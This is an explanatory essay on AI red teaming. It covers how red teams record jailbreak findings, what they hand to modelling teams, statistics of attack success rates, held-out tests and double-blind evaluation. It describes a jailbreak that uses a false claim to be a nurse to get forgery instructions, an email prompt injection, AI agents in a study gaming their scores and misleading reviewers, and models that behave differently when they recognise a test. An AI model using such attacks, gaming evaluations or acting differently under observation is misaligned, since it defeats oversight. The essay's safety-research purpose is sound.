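Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss "purple teaming", in which people continually both attack and defend a system. Because a mitigation can introduce new risks, they think this may make attacks harder than a single round of red teaming would. That is plausible, but a single round is a weak comparison. They don't compare purple teaming with several rounds in which separate teams attack and repair, so their argument supports repetition more clearly than it supports merging the roles.

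Joint exercises can also give red teamers and defenders information that neither has alone. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes Google's red team as a "sparring partner" for its defenders. The red team keeps a detailed log of everything it does, and afterwards the two sides compare it with what the defenders noticed. The red team may not know which of its steps set off an alarm, and the defenders can't know what they missed until someone tells them. Both can learn this from the comparison without the red team building anything.

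Strict separation can also damage relations between red teamers and engineers. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on red teams that grade the defenders, where grading often led to blame, distrust and low morale. A red teamer who appears only to announce failures will have more trouble getting them fixed than one whom the engineers know and like. Friendship can make it harder to report an embarrassing failure the week before a launch, but a hostile red team doesn't make a model safer if nobody listens to it.

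### Suggesting repairs without building or certifying them

Most of the benefits of joint work come from talking, so a reasonable compromise is to let red teamers discuss repairs freely. They can explain what they think has gone wrong, suggest a repair, comment on a draft and try to break it, but the modelling team chooses and builds the repair.

The modelling team usually knows more than the red teamer about how a repair would affect the rest of the model, even though the red teamer knows more about the attack. In the prescription case, the red teamer might suggest training the model to refuse every profession they can think of. The modelling team may know that this would also stop the model from answering a pharmacist's ordinary questions, and so prefer a filter that catches finished prescriptions.

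After the repair, red teamers can attack the model again and report what they tried and how often it worked. They should not certify that the fault is gone, because failed attacks can't prove that, and a red team that had vouched for a repair would have to admit a mistake if it later broke it. Even suggesting a repair gives a red teamer a small stake in the result, so a colleague should lead the retest.

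Some security teams already work in roughly this way. *How the Red Team Operates*, a page in the software company GitLab's public handbook, describes a red team that attacks the company's own systems. The team writes each recommendation for the group best placed to act on it, and that group decides how to carry it out. The red team also gives its tools and techniques to the defenders, who use them to improve how they detect attacks. After its secret operations, the red team meets security leaders and the leaders of the affected teams for 45 to 60 minutes, partly to confirm who is responsible for each recommendation.

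GitLab then records whether each recommendation was fully adopted, partly adopted or not adopted, which makes it harder for a team to accept a report and do nothing. But a red team that wants a high adoption rate could recommend only easy and popular changes, and a fully adopted change may still fail to stop the attack. The record would be more useful if it also included the result of a retest.

A small team can keep some of this separation even if everyone has to do both jobs. Two engineers can test each other's repairs, or borrow someone from another product for a day. If one person has to both build and test a repair, the team should say so in its report to the release decision-maker, because a clean result from that test deserves less weight.

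## What to hand over: attack data and hypotheses about causes

When one team finds a fault and another repairs it, the repair depends on what the first team writes down. A screenshot of a bad reply proves that the fault exists, but an engineer who has only the screenshot may be unable to reproduce the fault and can't tell how often it happens.

Suppose the modelling team has taught the forged-prescription chatbot to refuse novelists. A red teamer now writes to it in Portuguese, claims to be a nurse who has lost a prescription pad, and sometimes gets instructions for a forgery. The red teamer writes 40 versions of the request and sends each ten times, and 60 of the 400 attempts work. A good record of this finding might look like this:

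| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and settings | Post-training checkpoint of 3 March, usual system prompt, temperature 0.7, no outside filters |
| Conversations | All 400, complete, including the failures |
| Attempts and successes | 60 of 400 (15%), listed by prompt, each attempt counted once |
| Judge | A language model; a Portuguese speaker checked all the successes and 60 of the failures |
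| Severity | High: a pharmacist thought 22 of the 60 replies would help a forger |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone who writes Portuguese, with no technical skill |
| Attack family | False claims about the user's job (provisional) |
| Suspected cause | The model trusts people who claim a medical job |
| Test that could show the suspicion wrong | Send the same requests in English, still as a nurse; if few work, the suspicion is probably wrong |

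An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in different wordings or settings. The family entry is provisional because assigning an attack to a family involves a guess about the cause.

### Filling in the record

The full record can follow the first rough note, and most entries take little work if the red team's tools log them automatically.

People outside the company have a harder time giving developers the details they need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left an open box for the rest. An internal red team can also record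 settings that outsiders may not see, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature, which controls how much the replies vary.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, which first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. It also asks about child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material can be illegal, so the form directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. A red team that tests image generators needs a rule for this before it starts, because telling testers to attach everything could lead them to store or send illegal images.

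Severity ratings need reasons, since two testers may mean different things by "high". OpenAI commonly asks outside testers to document, among other things, the conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and how they decided on that level (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

Testers and developers may also disagree about whether a reply is a fault. After a round of testing, OpenAI works out which examples its policies cover and, where none applies, whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants. For example, testers found that GPT-4o sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which could help a fraudster but was also strange behaviour for an assistant.

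### Separating the technique from the weakness

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a finding by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. In their scam email example, the hidden instruction is the technique, and the weakness is the model's failure to separate instructions from the text it is processing.

The distinction between technique and weakness is probably the most important one for a repair. An engineer who knows only that a hidden line told the assistant to ignore its instructions may block that wording, and the scammer will find another. If the engineer also understands the weakness, they can train the model to disregard instructions inside emails, however they are worded. The developer could also stop the assistant from displaying links, which would limit the impact even when the attack works.

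It also matters who the user is, because closing a scammer's account might help, while closing the account of a distressed user who received a harmful answer would not.

The scheme has no separate place for how often an attack works or how sure the red team is about the weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that testers often don't know how likely a harmful answer is to recur or what caused it. Security researchers understand the weakness in the email example fairly well, but the red teamer in the Portuguese example is guessing, and the modelling team needs to know that.

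### What 60 successes in 400 attempts can show

The attack success rate in the Portuguese example is 60 divided by 400, or 15 per cent. Another 400 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 19 per cent. (This uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when rates are low.)

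The calculation treats all 400 attempts as independent, which makes the interval too narrow because each prompt was tried ten times. If ten attempts with one prompt are only as informative as two independent ones, the 400 are equivalent to about 80 independent attempts, and the interval widens to roughly 9 to 24 per cent.

In an extreme case, the same 60 successes could come from six prompts that work every time and 34 that never do. The modelling team should then look for what the six have in common. If every prompt works about 15 per cent of the time, the team will learn very little from comparing the successful prompts with the others. It can tell these cases apart only if the red teamer lists the results by prompt.

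The red teamer also has to define what counts as a success. If every prompt works on 15 per cent of attempts, and the red teamer counts a prompt as successful when any of its ten attempts works, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent, even though the model is no less safe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Huang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 89 per cent for their jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one. But their method generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method generated only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

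Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 requests to an older Llama model 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a very high temperature. At least one attempt worked for 83 per cent of the requests, although the model had ranked among the safest in an earlier comparison.

Errors by an automated judge can also distort the measured rate. If the true rate is 10 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 7 per cent of failures as successes, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 10 + 0.07 × 90, or about 15 per cent.

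A repair may change how often the judge makes mistakes, for example if the model learns to refuse in an unfamiliar way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Such problems often can't be corrected later unless someone has kept very detailed data, which is a good reason to hand over all 400 conversations.

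### Two explanations that need different repairs

The red teamer suspects that the model complies because the user claims to have a medical job. A colleague thinks the job is irrelevant and that the model refuses less often in Portuguese because most of its safety training was in English. Both explanations fit the 60 successes, since the user wrote in Portuguese and claimed to be a nurse in every prompt.

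To separate the explanations, the red team can change one thing at a time. It can send 200 requests in English in which the user claims to be a nurse, and another 200 in Portuguese in which the user doesn't mention a job.

| Test | Expected successes if language is the cause | Expected successes if the claimed job is the cause | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, supposed nurse | Few | About 30 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
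| Portuguese, no job mentioned | About 30 of 200 | Few | 4 of 200 |

These results favour the claimed job as the cause. Few successes in both tests would have suggested that the attack needs the job and the language together. Around 30 in both would have pointed to something else the prompts share, such as the story about the lost pad. The red team should write down what it expects before running the tests, because it's easy to explain afterwards why any result supports a favourite theory.

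If language is the cause, the modelling team could translate its safety training data. Microsoft did this for a small model, using another model to translate and checking the results, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). If the claimed job is the cause, translation will probably do little. The team would do better to write examples in which supposed nurses, pharmacists and vets ask for help with a forgery, and others in which they ask ordinary questions about their work and get proper answers.

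### Training examples and automated tests

The most direct way to use a successful attack is to write the reply the model should have given and train the model on it. But 60 examples about a lost prescription pad may mostly teach the model to handle that one scenario. The modelling team can therefore use the successful prompts, except any the red team keeps for the retest, to generate many others with different jobs, languages and documents.

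*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work. It attacks a model, keeps the successful attacks and tries several ways of training on them. One method pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. Another uses reinforcement learning to reward safe replies to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the reply must be both safe and complete, so an unnecessary refusal earns nothing. The system can also mix in older safety examples and ordinary tasks, such as maths problems, to stop the model from losing what it had already learned.

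The red team's prompts can also become automated tests that are easy enough to repeat on later checkpoints. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Human testers had found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. For some of these problems, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own. A language model prepares the requests that DALL-E 3 receives. OpenAI therefore used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that model had refused the forbidden requests or rewritten them enough to comply with the policy.

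This makes good use of expensive human work, but the new prompts are probably more like the testers' prompts than the next attacker's. Checking the text of a request can also miss a harmful image. Testers of DALL-E 2 got around its defences with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones. A test for that trick could be automated only after a person had thought of it.

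### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models, which it released in April 2024, shows how these pieces fit together. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a cycle with five stages:

1. The modelling team assembled safety training data, improving public datasets and creating new ones in response to the red team's reports.
2. It trained the models on this data, mixed with the other examples it was using in post-training.
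3. It ran safety and quality tests on different versions and chose candidates to send to the red team.
4. The red team, which worked independently of the modelling team, attacked the candidates.
5. Microsoft used the test results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses for the next round of training.

The red team simulated two kinds of attacker, an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content and a somewhat more skilled one who uses public jailbreaks and simple encodings. It automated much of the testing and corrected the automatic scores by hand. For comparison, it ran the same tests on models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

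Haider and colleagues found that after several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content on average. They measured this with prompts the red team had used, and the modelling team had built training data from the same red team's reports. The improvement is probably real for the kinds of attack the red team had tried, but the result is much weaker evidence about other attacks. The comparison also covers several rounds at once, so it can't show how much each round contributed.

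Microsoft's red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the series, in four languages. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But when testers drew it into a role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

Microsoft continued the practice in 2025, and the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* describes its approach as "almost identical" to the one for Phi-3. An independent red team examined the model repeatedly during post-training, and the modelling team created new datasets to address the red team's feedback. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on public safety data and on examples that Microsoft generated to elicit behaviour the model should refuse. This material is similar, but a developer can produce such examples without a red team.

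### How a handover can fail

As with the novelist prompts, a modelling team may block the exact wording without fixing the weakness. In the Portuguese example, the original prompts might go from succeeding 60 times in 400 to 2 in 400, while prompts from someone claiming to be a vet still succeed 55 times in 400.

Zheng and colleagues found a large gap of this sort in Safin-1, one of the four models they trained. The success rate of attacks similar to those used in training fell from 2.1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. The success rate of X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several messages and that they left out of training, fell from 65 per cent to 43 per cent. Some of the gap may exist because X-Teaming is a stronger attack that exploits other weaknesses. The results also come from single runs.

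Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeatedly patching new vulnerabilities can cause this, for example by making a model decline legitimate medical questions. The attack success rate can't reveal this problem, since a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score.

The modelling team therefore needs to test harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as a nurse asking in Portuguese about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the share of attacks that succeed falls from 15 to 1 per cent but the share of harmless questions that the model answers falls from 97 to 80 per cent, the repair has made the chatbot much less useful to nurses.

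Haider and colleagues tested the Phi-3 models with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Phi-3-mini refused 75 per cent of the harmful prompts, but also 23 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers describe a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful prompts more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The trade-off can't be very strict, because a Llama 3 model of roughly twice the size refused 82 per cent of the harmful prompts and only 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The test covered only finished models, so it can't show how many of Phi-3-mini's refusals of harmless prompts came from the break-fix cycle.

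Zheng and colleagues try to prevent the problem by rejecting any new version that falls too far below the original model in answering harmless requests or following instructions. Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the version before it, stops small losses from adding up over several rounds. The share of harmless requests answered rose for two of their four final models and fell by 2.8 percentage points for each of the other two.

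The red team can cause excessive refusal by handing over prompts that were never harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the earlier comparison, they found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A modelling team that used such prompts as examples of what to refuse would train the model to be unhelpful.

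Red teamers can easily leave out failed attempts, because failures seem uninteresting and the modelling team asked for the successes. But without the failures, the modelling team can't calculate a success rate, and a useless repair can look excellent. Suppose every prompt in the Portuguese example works 15 per cent of the time, and the modelling team receives only the 60 successful conversations. If it sends those 60 prompts once more to the unrepaired model, about nine will work. A repair that did nothing would therefore seem to have cut successes from 60 to about nine.

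A starting success rate of 100 per cent is therefore suspicious, and the modelling team can check it by rerunning the prompts on the old checkpoint. Leaving out failed attacks does less harm when the attacks are used only for training. Zheng and colleagues train only on successful attacks, but measure the improvement on separate requests.

People can start to treat a guess about the cause as fact when they pass it on. Suppose the colleague's theory had gone into the record, and someone had shortened "we suspect it refuses less often in Portuguese" to "it refuses less often in Portuguese". The modelling team might then have spent two weeks translating training data, after which the original attack worked 52 times in 400 instead of 60. That fall of two percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points, so the translation may have achieved nothing.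 The English version of the attack would probably have worked as often as before. Testing it before starting the repair would have taken an afternoon and saved most of the two weeks.

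## How to retest after a repair without spoiling the test

If the modelling team trains the chatbot on all 400 conversations from the Portuguese example, rerunning the same 40 prompts will prove very little, as in the novelist case.

The more the red team tells the modelling team about a failure, the better they can repair the fault, but the less the same test proves afterwards. Telling them only that the model failed would protect the test, but they would have to guess what was wrong, and a bad guess would waste a round of repair.

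### How much to tell the modelling team

There are several options between those extremes, and each row of this table gives away more than the row above it.

| What the red team discloses | Example | What the modelling team gains | What the same test can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "It failed" | A reason to act | Nearly as much as before, unless the team retries many times |
| Score | "15 per cent of attempts worked" | A way to compare two repairs | Slightly less, since the team can pick whichever version scores best |
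| Category of fault | "Forged medical documents" | A topic for new training examples | Less about the model's safety on other topics |
| Hypothesis | "It trusts people who claim a medical job" | A likely cause to repair | A good deal, though the team may write prompts much like the hidden ones |
| Examples | Ten full conversations | A way to reproduce the fault | Very little from those ten, and less from any close variants |
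| All data | All 400 conversations | Everything it needs to measure the fault and study the failures | Mainly that the model learned these prompts |

Sharing the hypothesis is probably the best way to help the engineers without spoiling the test. If they write their own examples of nurses and vets, and the hidden attacks then stop working, the repair has carried over to prompts they never saw. But the hypothesis may be wrong, and engineers will struggle to check it if they can't reproduce the fault, so they usually need some examples too.

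Within a single finding, the red team can share everything about some attacks and only a score for the rest.

Government evaluators take a similar position. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of public bodies that test AI, accepts that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve a model. It also advises evaluators to leave part of every benchmark unpublished. Withholding a small part may not be enough, because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. The network therefore thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce this risk substantially, but evaluators still disagree about how much.

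### Holding back whole families of attacks

In the Portuguese example, the red team filed all 40 prompts under one provisional family, false claims about the user's job. Suppose the user claiming to be a nurse asks for the forgery in five ways, such as requesting a blank form or asking the model to correct a draft. The red team can treat these as five narrower families, with eight prompts and 80 attempts each. It can then give three families to the modelling team and withhold the other two.

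| Attack families | Successes before the repair | Successes after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over (24 prompts) | 36 of 240 (15%) | 2 of 240 (0.8%) |
| Held out (16 prompts) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 18 of 160 (11%) |

Among the attack families that the modelling team saw, the success rate fell by about 14 percentage points (standard error about 2.4), which is far too large to be luck. Among the held-out families, it fell by 3.75 points (standard error about 3.8). If the repair had no effect on these attacks, a fall at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The true uncertainty is larger because the red team sent each prompt ten times, and results from the same prompt are not independent.

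The model now refuses three ways of asking for a forgery, but it still accepts users' claims to be nurses. If the repair had fixed that weakness, the held-out attacks should have failed too.

Adding the two groups together would have hidden the problem. Combined successes fell from 60 to 20 in 400 attempts, or from 15 to 5 per cent, and someone deciding on release who saw only those figures might think the repair had removed two-thirds of the risk.

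The held-out families might instead depend on a different weakness, in which case the repair could have worked on its intended target. To check, the red team can resend the held-out prompts without the claim to be a nurse. If few of them work, these attacks depend on the claimed job too, and the repair has failed.

The red team should hold out whole families of prompts, because a random selection would put near-copies in both the shared and held-out sets. A model that had learned to refuse requests for a blank form would then refuse the held-out versions too, and the repair would appear to work. The 50 prompts the red team might have kept in the novelist case had this flaw, since they all used the novelist's excuse.

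A held-out set of 160 attempts is also a little small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a repair that halves a 15 per cent success rate, the red team would need about 275 independent attempts before the repair and another 275 after it. With fewer, it can recognise a complete failure or a near-perfect repair, but it may miss a partial improvement.

The strongest objection to holding attacks back is that the people who could stop them don't know about them. Nobody should launch a model with a known, serious fault just to preserve a test. After the retest, the red team can hand over the two remaining attack families and find new ones for the next round. Replacing the test this way takes time and money, but it is much easier than replacing a model that is already in use.

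### Google's development and assurance evaluations

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google separated development evaluations from assurance evaluations when it built Gemini. Model developers could run development evaluations regularly to track each checkpoint and guide their next changes. Before deciding on a public release, Google ran assurance evaluations, which were "arm's-length" tests of critical safety categories with prompts that the development team could not see.

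The separation was meant to deal with contamination, in which test material gets into the training data, and with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for other developers last updated in November 2024, describes a scheme that it credits to the first Gemini technical report, from 2023. A group outside the model development team usually runs assurance evaluations after an important milestone or training run. The group strictly controls the datasets and passes only "high-level insights" back into training. Google also advises developers to make sure they haven't used test data to train the model "or other classifiers". If engineers train a filter on the red team's prompts, the chatbot may pass the retest even though the model behind the filter is as vulnerable as before.

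The two terms are harder to trace in later documents. A Google spokesperson still used both in April 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, and does not mention assurance evaluations by name. The list isn't exhaustive, so Google may well have continued to run them.

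Google still restricts feedback, but it has changed which tests the restriction covers. In the 2024 guide, the restriction covered assurance evaluations, while red-team discoveries could be used to reduce risks and improve tests. In the Gemini 3 Pro card and the May 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash card, it covers manual red teaming by outside specialists, who pass "high-level findings" to the model team. Google doesn't define the phrase. It could mean a category of fault or a detailed hypothesis with a few examples, which would give the engineers much more information.

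The May 2026 card gives figures for Google DeepMind's automated development evaluations, including an improvement of 3.9 percentage points over Gemini 3 Flash in text safety and no change for images. It describes the manual red teaming, done by people outside development, only in words such as "similar or improved safety performance". The figures are useful for tracking progress, but because those tests guided development, they are weaker evidence about the finished model than the red teaming results.

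### A test that the developer cannot see

Google's assurance evaluations depend on people within the company keeping secrets from each other. Secrecy is harder for an outside evaluator, because sending a prompt to a developer's servers normally reveals it to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody keeps them by mistake. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but developers rarely agree to that.

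In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluation, which is meant to avoid both risks. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain, the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party rents a machine with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory.
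2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that it is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Each may hide parts of its code from the other, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both parties approve the code, and the enclave runs the test.
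5. The enclave releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run on any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. An earlier test in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

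This required much less trust in Google than sending it the prompts and relying on a promise not to look, but the evaluators still had to trust it on several points. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted that arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its contents, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint.

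The method is also slow. Trask and colleagues say the main delay comes from legal agreements and code review, and they put the computing overhead below 5 per cent. The pilot ran on a machine with a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need many machines working together.

Double-blind evaluation protects a measurement but doesn't help with the repair. If AVERI found that Gemini explained how to forge a prescription, it would have to decide how much to tell Google, the same choice the red team faced in the Portuguese example. The enclave also couldn't stop Google from training on prompts that happened to resemble the hidden ones. Someone would still have to check that the model in the enclave was the one customers would use.

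### How repeated testing wears out a hidden test

A test can lose its value even if nobody outside the red team sees a prompt. Suppose the modelling team produces ten checkpoints, each with a true rate of harmful answers of 10 per cent on prompts of a certain kind. The red team runs each checkpoint on the same hidden set of 200 prompts and reports the scores.

The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. On average, the lowest of ten such scores lies about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, at 10 − 1.54 × 2.1, or about 6.7 per cent (6.9 by exact calculation). The team picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. That checkpoint seems to have cut the failure rate by a third, although none of the checkpoints is safer than the others.

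Reporting only pass or fail doesn't prevent this. If the pass mark is 15 or fewer harmful answers out of 200, each of these checkpoints has about a 14 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 79 per cent.

These figures are correct only if the ten results are independent. Checkpoints from one training run often fail on the same prompts, as Chang and colleagues found with small models, so chance would probably make their scores differ less in practice. But the figures also depend on the modelling team learning nothing from the scores. A team that notices which changes lower the score can gradually fit the model to the test without ever seeing it.

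Developers have strong incentives to pick the best of many results. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top score. Some variants were presumably better than others, but part of the top variant's lead was probably luck.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. In the example, it would fail about 10 per cent of another 200 prompts on average, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over. The red team has to write these prompts in advance and use them only once. If the checkpoint fails, the prompts can become training material, but the next candidate needs new ones.

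Replacing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. Google, which updates its query sets, warns that scores in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A red team can still compare the old and new checkpoints by running both on the new test.

Limiting the number of retests also helps. The red team might allow three for each repair and keep count, so that whoever decides on release can tell a pass on the first attempt from a pass on the tenth. But if the limit is very strict, engineers may keep a bad repair because they can't find out whether it worked. They can have their own development test to run as often as they like.

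New attackers are useful because new prompts from the same people may resemble the old ones. Weidinger and colleagues describe human testers who changed their approach during a conversation as Gemini replied. Adaptive testing of this kind makes it much harder to fit a model to the test in advance. But its results are harder to compare between checkpoints, so a red team would do well to use both a fixed hidden test and a few people who have never worked on the fault.

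### Ten repairs by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, used many of these precautions. AI agents looked for training methods that would fix ten faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and repaired small open models. A hidden test was essential because the agents could try about 150 methods for each fault in a typical search.

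Each agent knew the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's starting scores but saw none of the test questions. It wrote a training program, and a monitor checked the code for benchmark data or help from a stronger model. A separate evaluator then tested the trained model and returned a score for each benchmark. A repair also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden. They never told the agents about it, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, in a different domain or with new scenarios. A repair for lying under pressure shouldn't fail the test because the model still lies when told to. The held-out prescription attacks should be checked for the same reason, to make sure they depend on the claimed job.

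On all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden results to choose among the leading methods, which made that benchmark less suitable for a final test. They ran the final test with Petri, a tool that generates scenarios and tests a model over several messages. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

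This is good evidence that the repairs carried over to new tests, but the size of the gains is less certain. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers, but the agents were optimising that score and the humans had only one attempt. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that taking the best of about 150 noisy results biases the score upwards. For some faults, including power seeking, the hidden test was a different part of a benchmark the agents were already working on, so it is less independent.

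The agents also tried to benefit from chance, as in the ten-checkpoint example. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents copied a benchmark's format in the training data in ten attempts and tried to mislead the reviewer in eight, and some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, since the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and might have missed things that they would also miss.

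A later experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 separated repair from testing less clearly, because Petri supplied both the target for the repairs and the score. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72. Given the overlap, this result is more like a development evaluation than a final test.

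The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer because the method needs several good tests before the repair begins. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

### Models that recognise a test

Hiding the test prompts doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. A repaired chatbot might refuse someone claiming to be a nurse because the request resembles a red team's prompt, then help a real forger whose message looks more ordinary. The held-out attacks would fail, and the red team would wrongly conclude that the weakness was fixed.

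The 2026 evidence suggests that red teams should take seriously the possibility that a model will recognise a test. In Anthropic's replica of its worst incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation, and they might have behaved differently if they had believed it was real. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be more dangerous, because its results would look reassuring.

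When repairing larger models and the Opus checkpoint, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation or made it refuse more harmless requests. The rule against recognition is sensible because a repair that teaches a model to recognise evaluations can pass every other check. But it depends on measuring recognition, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues list tests that are hard for a model to recognise as a problem for future research.

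In the prescription case, the red team could send each held-out request both as a bare prompt and after several ordinary questions about doses and side effects. If the attack worked 1 per cent of the time as a bare prompt and 10 per cent of the time after the questions, the model might be recognising the test, although a long conversation can also weaken a model's refusals for other reasons. To distinguish between these explanations, the red team could add a third version that was as long as the second but contained obvious signs of a test.

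Real conversations are a good source of disguises. Google suggests using product logs to build safety tests, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend drawing on how customers already use a model, where the privacy policy allows it. A new model has no customers, so its red team would have to use an earlier model's logs or draw on the company's own staff. After launch, the red team can compare the attack's success rate in monitored use with its rate in the test. A much higher rate in real use would be a reason to reopen the finding.

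## Outside testers: informing the developer without approving the release

A company's own red team can start testing a checkpoint as soon as the modelling team saves it, but an outside tester must first agree with the developer on which version to test, for how long, and what the tester may publish. The advantage of outside testing is that the release decision-maker hears from people whose employer has no launch at stake.

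Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of this work. CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the agreements gave it access to new models before and after release. Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Rival companies occasionally do the testing too.

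### Access and time

An outside tester with only the public version of a chatbot can do little more than a customer can. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI for testing its safeguards against biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the internal policy on what counts as misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). With the scores, a tester can tell whether a failed attack came close and refine it.

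Real attackers don't have this access. An attack that took AISI a week with bans turned off might take a real attacker months, or get them banned on the first day. Outside testers should therefore record what access they had for each finding, just as internal testers record the checkpoint and settings.

Before launch, some outside testers get less than a week with a model and others get more than four weeks. If a repair and retest take three weeks, as in the earlier example, a tester with one week can report a fault, but their access will end before they can see the repair. Longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release date.

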